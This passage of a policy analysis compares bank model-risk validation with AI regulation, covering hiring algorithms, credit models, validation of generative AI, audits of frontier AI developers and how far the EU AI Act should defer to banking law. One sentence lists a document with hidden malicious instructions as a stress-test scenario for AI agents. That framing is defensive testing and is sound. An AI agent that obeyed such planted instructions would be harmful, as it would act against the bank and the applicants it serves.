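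| Method of choosing whom to interview | Share of those chosen who were Black or Hispanic | Share of those chosen whom the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. One of Li and colleagues' three checks on these estimates used the company's practice of assigning applicants at random to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting talent that the data missed. The main limitation is that "success" mostly means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it. The economists had job ratings and promotion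 records for only a small number of employees, and these were consistent with the hiring results.

Rejections can also add up across employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied models from one vendor, pymetrics, used by many employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, even though different pymetrics models assessed them. The significance of that figure depends on how often each model rejects people. If each independently rejected half its applicants, only about one person in 1,000 would be rejected all ten times. No single employer could detect such a pattern, nor could an audit of one model. This is a strong reason to give a regulator or independent researchers access to a vendor's combined records.

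### The same gap in lending

Banks have the same problem as employers, though in a milder form. A credit model tested on accepted borrowers looks better than it is, because the riskiest applicants are missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) has unusually good evidence on this, because a small-loans business had approved some applicants at random, so its records included people whom a model would have refused. Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid, a common remedy, improved the models only modestly. Correcting the lender's measure of a model's accuracy helped more. Using the corrected measure to decide how many applicants to accept would have raised profit by about 8%.

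The example bank could run a similar trial with recent immigrants by lending €10,000 to each of 400 people whose estimated default probability is 8%. If the model is right, about 32 will default, and chance would rarely produce fewer than 21. If the true rate is 3%, about 12 will default. The trial would distinguish between these two rates, and the bank would lose roughly €192,000 if the model is right or €72,000 if the true rate is 3%, before counting interest. Defaults would also damage the borrowers' credit records, so the bank should start with smaller loans to the applicants it is least sure about.

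Bank rules discourage learning through exploration, because the capital rules add a safety margin when data are scarce. That margin can count against the same applicants an exploring algorithm would favor because little is known about them.

Credit bureau records can show lenders whether the applicants they refused went on to repay other lenders. Employers have no comparable record of how rejected candidates perform in other jobs, and few people would want one. Interviewing a random sample of low-scoring applicants is probably the best available substitute for backtesting a hiring tool.

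### The conditions behind bank validation

Known outcomes help validation work in banks, and so do examiners with access and power. The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities similar access but sets no schedule of examinations. Every two years, EU countries must report to the Commission on whether their authorities have enough money and staff. Since there are far more employers than banks, authorities would do better to examine the relatively few vendors of hiring tools than the employers who use them.

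Banks also have capital at stake. An employer loses money on a bad hire but almost nothing by rejecting a good applicant. Fines are a weak substitute for having capital at stake because they depend on detection. If a vendor thinks there is a 1% chance of a €1 million fine, its expected cost is €10,000, less than the hypothetical €12,000 review. Restricting the tool until the vendor fixes a fault would be closer to what bank supervisors do, and it would reduce the vendor's sales immediately.

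The last condition is that someone inside the company can say no. That power is fragile even in banks, as JPMorgan's reviewers found in 2012. The AI Act gives authority to the people who oversee a system in use, but not to an employee who thinks the company should not launch it. A law can require that objections reach the board but cannot ensure that directors listen, although written objections make it harder for them to claim later that they did not know.

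Hiring tools therefore meet few of these conditions without help from the law. A tool that forecasts when a factory machine will break down meets more of them. The company using it soon learns whether the machine failed and bears the loss, so it has good reason to validate the forecasts without a new legal duty.

### Validating generative models

American bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance, but *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) applies the earlier framework to it. Conceptual soundness is harder to judge because banks usually get these models from vendors or open-source projects that share little about how the models were developed. Validators can still examine the bank's own choices, such as the wording of prompts, the model's settings and any extra training. In outcomes analysis, they have to check for false statements and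 test whether the model still performs well when its inputs change.

These methods work well when the answer can be checked. Suppose validators at the example bank check the language model's reading of 1,000 employment letters, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes a letter, and find 20 errors. An error rate of 2% may be tolerable. But if 15 of the errors are among the 100 letters from foreign employers, the rate for those applicants is 15%, against less than 1% for everyone else. The methods work less well when the model drafts advice for loan officers, because there may be several good answers and human graders will disagree about them.

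According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), conventional model risk management largely assumes that a validated model stays stable between reviews. The loan model's formula changes only when the bank changes it, but a vendor can update a language model at any time. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping the 1,000 letters and repeating the test after every update, which takes little work once people have recorded the right answers. It should also require vendors to announce updates in advance.

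AI agents strain the method further, because their tasks have many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it completes a 20-step task correctly only about 82% of the time:

0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.82

Validators therefore have to test whole tasks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* also draws on bank stress tests, which examine severe but plausible conditions instead of average ones. For an agent, this could mean a document that contains hidden malicious instructions, or a payment system that fails halfway through a transfer. Such tests show how an agent can fail but give little idea of how often it will, because the validators choose the scenarios.

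### Independent review and internal audit at AI developers

Comparison with outcomes is of little use for some risks from the most capable AI models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, because the failure rate would become known only after serious harm. Testing beforehand also has limits. If 1,000 attempts to misuse a model all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Developers therefore need other kinds of evidence, including evidence of how well they control their models.

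Internal audit is one way to check how an AI company manages risk. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for checking that they manage the largest risks adequately. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examined how an audit department that reports to the board could do this. Outside evaluators already test particular models for dangerous abilities, but Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone checked company-wide controls or compliance with the developers' own safety policies.

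Published commitments were limited at the time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' safety policies. On internal audit, Microsoft scored 50%, Anthropic 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI 10% each. OpenAI scored highest on outside review, at 50%, because it required third parties to test its security and safeguards, though not its compliance with its own policy. The scores cover only written commitments, so companies could be doing more or less in practice.

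Auditing AI companies raises serious practical problems. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major new model comes out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss two or three releases. People with the right skills are scarce, and giving auditors access to a model's inner workings creates another way for secrets to leak. Auditors may also struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company that its founders still run. Gomez and colleagues propose combining a permanent head of audit inside the company with outside specialists, auditing some controls more often than others, and limiting sensitive access to those who need it. The design is sensible, but they did not test it at any company.

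Requiring only internal audit would copy just part of the bank system, in which auditors check the work of validators. If a developer had auditors but no independent validators, the auditors would be checking a process that lacks its most important step.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead proposes that third parties verify developers' safety claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Developers can now strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. A bank that could choose when examiners came and what they published would be examined much less rigorously. Outside auditors would be more independent than employees, but unless the law gave them a right of access, a developer could decline to invite the most critical ones.

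### The danger of paperwork

The main objection to borrowing from bank model validation is that validation can turn into paperwork. A company can write a policy, fill in a template and file a report without learning anything about its model. In the comparison by Gomez and colleagues, audits of models are the most expensive, disrupt releases the most and go out of date the fastest, while audits of committees and reporting lines are cheap and stay valid for longer. A company that wants the cheapest certificate will prefer to have its committees and reporting lines audited, although those audits examine the model least directly. Bank supervision has the same weakness when the ECB orders a bank only to document its method.

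*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* describes effective challenge as an adversarial process, "not a document review." This is correct but doesn't fully answer the objection, because it defines good validation without showing that companies will do it. A stronger reply is that lawmakers can require evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as a test that an outsider can rerun, a list of changes that reviewers forced, and error rates for each group of people the system scores. The CFPB's examiners learned most about card lenders by training alternative models, not by reading the lenders' policies.

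Validation documents are useful even when they do not prevent a failure. Before JPMorgan lost $6 billion, its reviewers had recorded that the process behind its new risk model was "error prone." The bank used the model anyway, but investigators could later see from the record that it had been warned.

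## When a general AI law should give way

Bankers and consumer groups both say they want simpler rules, but they disagree about which duties are duplicates. Few people would defend requiring a bank to describe the same model in two formats. But if lawmakers remove a duty that only looks redundant, applicants the bank refuses lose a protection, while the bank saves money.

### The case for putting sector rules first

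American banking associations want Congress to pass a national AI law that overrides state laws and adds few requirements for banks. The American Bankers Association told members of the House Financial Services Committee that its standards should not be "duplicative or inconsistent" with the risk management banks already have to do, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges federal regulation of AI, level playing field for financial services* (2026). SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's trade association, and other groups went further. They wanted any federal privacy law to exempt all financial institutions, and a federal standard to replace state laws on automated decisions.

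European banks are already subject to the AI Act, so they ask for compliance with banking law to count as compliance with more of the Act's duties. Article 17(4) already allows this for most of the quality management duties. In the German Banking Industry Committee's *Comments on the European Commission’s proposal from 19 November 2025* (2026), five associations propose extending it to other duties that overlap with banking law. They believe this would cut costs without reducing protection.

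Lithuania's vice-minister of finance, Kizenevič (2026), in *Digital Omnibus*, accepted that EU financial rules are strict for good reasons but argued that they have become too complex for new firms to grow. In the same collection of essays, JPMorgan's UK chief executive, Anna Dunn, complained that banks must manage "the same risks in two different ways". Her main example is cybersecurity, where she says two EU laws require nearly the same controls, so the second adds supervisors and incident reports without improving risk management. Her argument is good for cybersecurity because both laws are meant to prevent the same attacks, but it is harder to make for credit scoring, where one regime protects the bank's money and the other protects the applicants.

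Banks also argue that their supervisors know them best. AFME's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) asks governments to put financial authorities in charge of all AI systems that financial firms use, because these authorities already have access to the firms and assess their model risk. This is a reason to let financial supervisors enforce a general law, as the AI Act mostly does for credit scoring, but not to drop the law's duties. However, the European Parliament noted in its resolution *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025) that supervisors lack AI-specific expertise and suitable tools for assessing advanced models.

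The bankers' requests are also in tension with each other. In its *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform to Promote Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2025), the Consumer Bankers Association called the 2011 model risk guidance the right foundation and asked regulators to apply it to non-bank lenders too. But it also asked them to confirm that the lowest-risk models need no independent review, and it complained that examiners could criticise a bank's model governance when no harm had occurred. American regulators have since addressed much of that complaint. The case for exempting banks depends on close supervision, so it weakens each time banks win lighter supervision.

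### The case for applying both

The European Banking Authority compared the duties under the two regimes and concluded that they largely complement each other and have no significant conflicts. Both sides now cite this work. The German banks say it shows that financial law already covers the AI Act's requirements to a great extent, but this is hard to reconcile with Vixio's analysis, which counted only one comparison as fully aligned. Dunn more cautiously treats it as a reason to consider exemptions from particular duties, and reports that the authority's chair wrote to the Commission on the subject.

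In its resolution, the European Parliament believed that existing financial law was mostly sufficient and that more legislation would add complexity. But it made this view conditional on continuous supervision, effective enforcement and clear responsibility for compliance, and it wanted authorities to watch for gaps that put consumers at risk. It supported the AI Act's choice of financial supervisors as enforcers and did not ask for banks to be exempt.

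The European Parliament recommended that supervisors prioritise tangible risks over abstract or theoretical ones. This could work badly for applicants, because wrongful refusals can look theoretical to a supervisor until somebody measures them.

Applying both regimes also creates more work when authorities cannot cooperate. The European Central Bank may share confidential findings only where EU law explicitly allows it. It warned that the authorities enforcing the AI Act would have to repeat investigations it had already carried out. Some of the duplication comes from secrecy rules, which lawmakers could change without changing the duties that either regime places on banks.

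### The case for a minimum that no sector can undercut

BEUC, which represents more than 40 European consumer organisations, wants the AI Act to apply in every industry. Its *AI Omnibus* (2026) urged negotiators not to weaken the link between the Act and sector law. It also warned against tying fundamental rights assessments to data protection assessments, because companies might then overlook rights other than privacy. After the vote, BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that moving machinery out of the Act's direct scope could create gaps, because machinery rules were not designed with AI in mind. Such gaps would arise mainly if the Commission wrote the new AI provisions for machinery badly or late.

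Norwood (2026), a researcher at the campaign group Finance Watch, similarly argues that lawmakers approved existing EU financial legislation before AI systems were in wide use, and that the EU has no common rules on compensation for harm that AI causes. A law's age is by itself weak evidence that it is inadequate for AI. A ban on discrimination, for example, can apply to both a scorecard and a machine-learning model if someone can detect the discrimination.

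American groups mostly defend sector law against attempts to weaken it. A House bill, H.R. 4801, would let financial firms that use AI request waivers of consumer and investor protection laws. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Oppose the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026), 90 organisations objected that the bill would give people no remedy for inaccurate data and not require firms to disclose their use of AI. Others defend state law, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, which warned that a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws would stop a state from using its own discrimination law against a lender whose software gave single women better mortgage prices than married couples. The groups therefore want general and sector laws each to remain enforceable regardless of changes to the other.

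Consumer groups and bankers agree that supervisors do not check non-bank lenders as closely as banks. People refused by a bank are likely to apply to those lenders next, so the 5,100 people refused in the example bank's fairness test would leave the best-supervised part of the market when they most needed protection. A general AI law would still cover non-bank lenders if it exempted only banks, but not if it exempted credit scoring.

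### Six tests for each duty

A legislator can settle much of this dispute by asking the same questions about each duty, rather than about banking law as a whole.

1. Does the sector rule address the same harm? If it protects only the bank, meeting it says little about the applicants.
2. Does it bind? A bank can depart from guidance without breaking the law, so deferring to guidance can turn a duty into a suggestion.
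3. Does anyone examine compliance with it? Supervisors have to look for this particular harm. ETA, a trade association for payments companies, asked Maryland's legislators for the bank exemption that it said was in Colorado's 2024 law. The wording it quoted required only that a bank be subject to examination under guidance on high-risk AI. It left out Colorado's condition that the guidance be at least as strict as the state's law.
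4. Does it cover every firm doing the same thing? If not, the general law has to stay in force for the rest, and lawmakers should expect complaints about unequal competition.
5. Can affected people rely on it? An applicant can use a right to an explanation, but has no use for a confidential validation report.
6. What happens if regulators weaken it? The general duty should come back into force without a new statute.

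Some tests matter more than others. If the sector rule and the general law address different harms, the sector rule cannot replace the general duty, however well supervisors enforce it. If applicants cannot invoke the sector rule, strong examination by supervisors can partly make up for that. The last test matters more for how lawmakers should write the clause than for whether they should defer.

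### The tests applied to the loan model

The table applies the tests to the example bank's loan model in the EU, assuming that the bank does not use the model to calculate capital. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on lending, banks should document automated credit models, test their performance regularly, and have procedures to detect and prevent bias. Supervisors and banks must make every effort to follow the guidelines, but the guidelines are not law.

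| Test | Documentation | Performance monitoring | Bias testing | Explanation to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same harm? | Partly | Partly, as it centres on losses | Partly, and in little detail | Yes |
| Binding? | Mostly guidelines | Mostly guidelines | Guidelines | Yes |
| Examined? | Yes, at banks | Yes, at banks | Not as a main aim of bank supervision | By consumer authorities, to varying degrees |
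| Covers every lender? | No | No | No | Most consumer lenders |
| Can applicants rely on it? | No | No | Only on separate discrimination law | Yes |
| If it weakens? | The AI Act's contents still apply | The duty as deployer weakens too, but not the duty as provider | The AI Act's duty still applies | The AI Act's own right applies |
| Sensible result | One file with the AI Act's contents | One process that also covers refused applicants | Keep the general duty | Defer to consumer credit law |

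The right to an explanation is the clearest case for a general AI law giving way. The Consumer Credit Directive's version binds non-bank lenders as well as banks. The AI Act's own right is only a fallback, so it would apply without a new vote if the EU repealed the directive's. Other clauses that defer to sector rules could copy this design.

Bank documentation does less well on this test because validators write it for the bank to read, but the bank can easily fix this by adding to its existing file whatever the AI Act requires. Banking law can govern that file with little loss, as long as the general law sets the minimum contents.

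Sharing a file is not enough for performance monitoring, because a bank's default reports leave out the applicants it refused. One process could serve both the bank rules and the AI law if the bank added refusal rates by group every month and credit bureau records of refused applicants once a year. The AI Act's condition of equivalent protection encourages banks to do this as providers of AI systems, but not as deployers.

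Bias testing should stay in the general AI law. EU anti-discrimination law bans lenders from discriminating by ethnicity and lets refused applicants sue, but it does not require lenders to measure whether they discriminate, and the evidence stays inside the bank. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025), an article on consumer groups' objections to American rule changes, explains that lenders guard their algorithms as trade secrets, so statistics on who gets loans may be the only way to find out whether the algorithms are biased.

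An American state could reasonably have deferred to federal rules on bias testing in early 2025, but not after the CFPB dropped disparate impact in July 2026. It could reasonably have deferred on explanations at both times, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, covers non-bank lenders and lets applicants sue.

### Fixed and changing benchmarks

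A law that defers to bank rules has to specify which version applies. It can use a fixed benchmark, meaning the rules as they stood on a certain date, or a changing benchmark that follows the rules as regulators amend them.

If Colorado had tied its 2024 exemption to the federal rules in force on the day the governor signed the law, the example bank would have had to keep searching for less discriminatory models after the CFPB dropped disparate impact in order to stay exempt. Applicants would have kept their protection. But the bank would also have had to follow guidance that no examiner checked and no agency updated, and it would not have benefited from improvements to the federal rules. After ten years, a fixed benchmark might describe good practice poorly.

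A benchmark that changes with the sector rule gives the bank one current rulebook, but it lets another body rewrite the law. For this reason, some American state constitutions restrict a legislature's power to adopt future federal rules in advance. A single amendment can also change several things. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that the 2026 rule also weakened the ban on discouraging people from applying, and practically ended for-profit lenders' ability to run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. A state law that deferred to the whole regulation would have adopted all of these changes.

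Neither kind of benchmark detects a change in enforcement. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB told Congress in the spring of 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. Its new rule did not take effect until July, so for a time the text of the old rule was unchanged but the agency was not applying its disparate impact provisions.

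The best compromise is probably for a general AI law to let banks follow their regulators' current rules, including any tighter versions, but to end that deference after a notice period if regulators weaken the rules. With 12 months' notice, banks would have had until July 2027 to resume testing after the CFPB's change. Colorado's 2024 clause allowed for tighter rules but had no notice period for weaker ones.

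Someone also has to decide whether the rules have weakened. If courts decide, banks learn the answer only when someone sues them. A named official could publish a finding, which would be quicker but would invite lobbying. The official should consider examination practice as well as the text of the rules. That would be difficult for an American state, because examination findings are confidential and a state cannot order a federal agency to release them. The state would have to rely on public evidence, such as the OCC's 2025 bulletin on disparate impact.

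### Review clauses

A review clause makes lawmakers or officials reconsider the arrangement after a set time. The European Parliament called for continuous monitoring of gaps and duplication, but nothing happens if nobody does it. The Commission missed its deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems by at least ten months, so a clause that only requires a report may achieve little.

The important choice is who has to act to end deference. Under H.R. 4801, an agency that found an immediate danger to consumers could not withdraw a waiver without a court order, which Americans for Financial Reform fears would come only after widespread harm. By contrast, a sunset clause ends deference automatically, say after five years, unless lawmakers renew it, so banks would have to show that the arrangement works. But a bank may spend heavily on merging its procedures and then have to separate them again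 because a parliament ran out of time to vote. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by setting the vote a year before the expiry date and letting deference lapse only for the duties that failed the review.

### One report for two authorities

The German banks want to report serious AI incidents through the online portal they already use for payment and technology incidents. ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, supports a single reporting channel if it replaces the existing ones and the laws use the same definitions and triggers. AFME is more sceptical and warned that a planned EU entry point for cyber and data-breach reports could add complexity, according to Finadium's *AFME*.

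The condition about triggers matters most. A bank has to report a major technology incident within about a day, most breaches of personal data within 72 hours and a serious AI incident within 15 days. If attackers stole the loan applications and shut down the lending system, one form could cover the first two reports. If the loan model discriminated, only the AI Act's duty would apply, so there would be no other report to combine it with. A shared portal would still spare the bank from learning another system.

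A shared report is useful only if both authorities may read it, so the European Central Bank's proposal to let supervisors exchange confidential information would probably remove more duplication than a new form would. A single document could also hold both the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments if the law kept their questions separate, so that a good answer about data security could not substitute for one about wrongful refusals. The German banks want the two assessments aligned, while BEUC opposes even cross-references between them.

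### Penalties from two authorities

A bank that trained its model on unlawfully processed data about ethnicity could break both the AI Act and data protection law. If the bank had a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fines would be €60 million under the AI Act and €80 million under data protection law, or €140 million in total.

EU law already limits such double punishment. Authorities setting a fine under the AI Act must consider fines that other authorities have imposed for the same conduct. In two 2022 judgments, the EU's Court of Justice accepted parallel proceedings if the laws pursue different aims, companies can foresee the overlap, the authorities coordinate, and the total penalty is proportionate. The total still depends on judgement, so a bank cannot calculate its exposure in advance.

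A cap on the combined fine, at the higher of the two maximums, would be better than barring the second authority from acting once the first has imposed a penalty. In this case, the cap would limit the total to €80 million and leave both authorities free to order the bank to change the model. A bar would be a mistake because a €100,000 fine from a lenient supervisor would protect the bank from a serious fine.

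### What compliance costs

Those who complain about the cost of overlap seldom estimate it. Neither Dunn nor AFME gives a figure. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the cost of registering systems "negligible", also without giving a figure. BEUC also criticised the European Commission for proposing the Omnibus without an impact assessment. The Commission had consulted the public, invited companies to describe their experience and asked a panel of small firms what they needed. Those methods are good at identifying what companies find difficult, but they do not measure the cost.

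The best-known estimates date from April 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission estimated the cost of meeting the duties for an average high-risk system that costs €170,000, largely by multiplying the hours each task should take by standard wages.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements for one system | €6,000–7,000 |
| Checking that the system complies | €3,000–7,500 |
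| Human oversight by the user | €5,000–8,000 a year |
| Setting up a quality management system from nothing | €193,000–330,000 |
| Maintaining the quality management system | €71,400 a year |

The last two figures come from a study that the Commission ordered to support its proposal. All the figures date from three years before the final law, when nobody could yet observe what companies spent.

At the upper estimates, the first three items would cost the example bank €22,500 in the first year, or €2.25 for each of its 10,000 loans. The oversight figure looks low, because spending ten minutes reviewing each refusal would take 850 hours and cost €34,000 at €40 an hour. Even so, quality management is by far the largest item for a company that starts without it, and Article 17(4) already spares banks most of that work. Extending the clause to the other duties, as the German banks propose, would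 probably save much less, and the clause would then apply to the duties that protect applicants most directly.

Delays in approving models may cost banks more than the paperwork does. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, argued that applying the 2011 guidance to generative or adaptive AI had delayed approvals by up to nine months, according to PYMNTS. This is an industry figure for the longest delays, not an average, and the 2026 guidance no longer covers generative AI. But the scale is plausible. If a new loan model would save the example bank €600,000 a year in unexpected defaults, a nine-month delay would cost €450,000. Review could also stop a bad model, so the full cost of a delay depends on how many models reviewers improve or reject, and banks do not publish that number.

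### Whether finance should get the equivalence power

Banks can reasonably ask why the equivalence power in the Omnibus covers products but not finance. Large banks get far more supervisory visits than toy factories do. Dunn also notes that the Commission has already used a similar power under the Cyber Resilience Act to exempt sectors such as carmaking.

But the power depends on what sector rules require, not on how heavily a sector is regulated, and finance would gain little from it today. The European Banking Authority found full alignment on only one duty, explanation, and the AI Act already gives way there. Banking law has no binding equivalent to the AI Act's requirement to test lending models for bias. The power also would not cover the fundamental rights impact assessment. It could help with overlapping parts of documentation, logging and monitoring, but banks can already merge much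 of that work.

But there is no good reason to exclude finance permanently. If the EU later wrote rules on representative data and bias testing into financial law, making banks prove compliance twice would serve no purpose. Consumer credit law would be a better place for those rules than banking law, because it covers non-bank lenders and gives applicants rights they can use themselves. The Commission could then switch off the matching AI Act duties one at a time, for every lender the new rules covered. Companies that only sell credit scores would remain under the Act unless the new rules covered them too.
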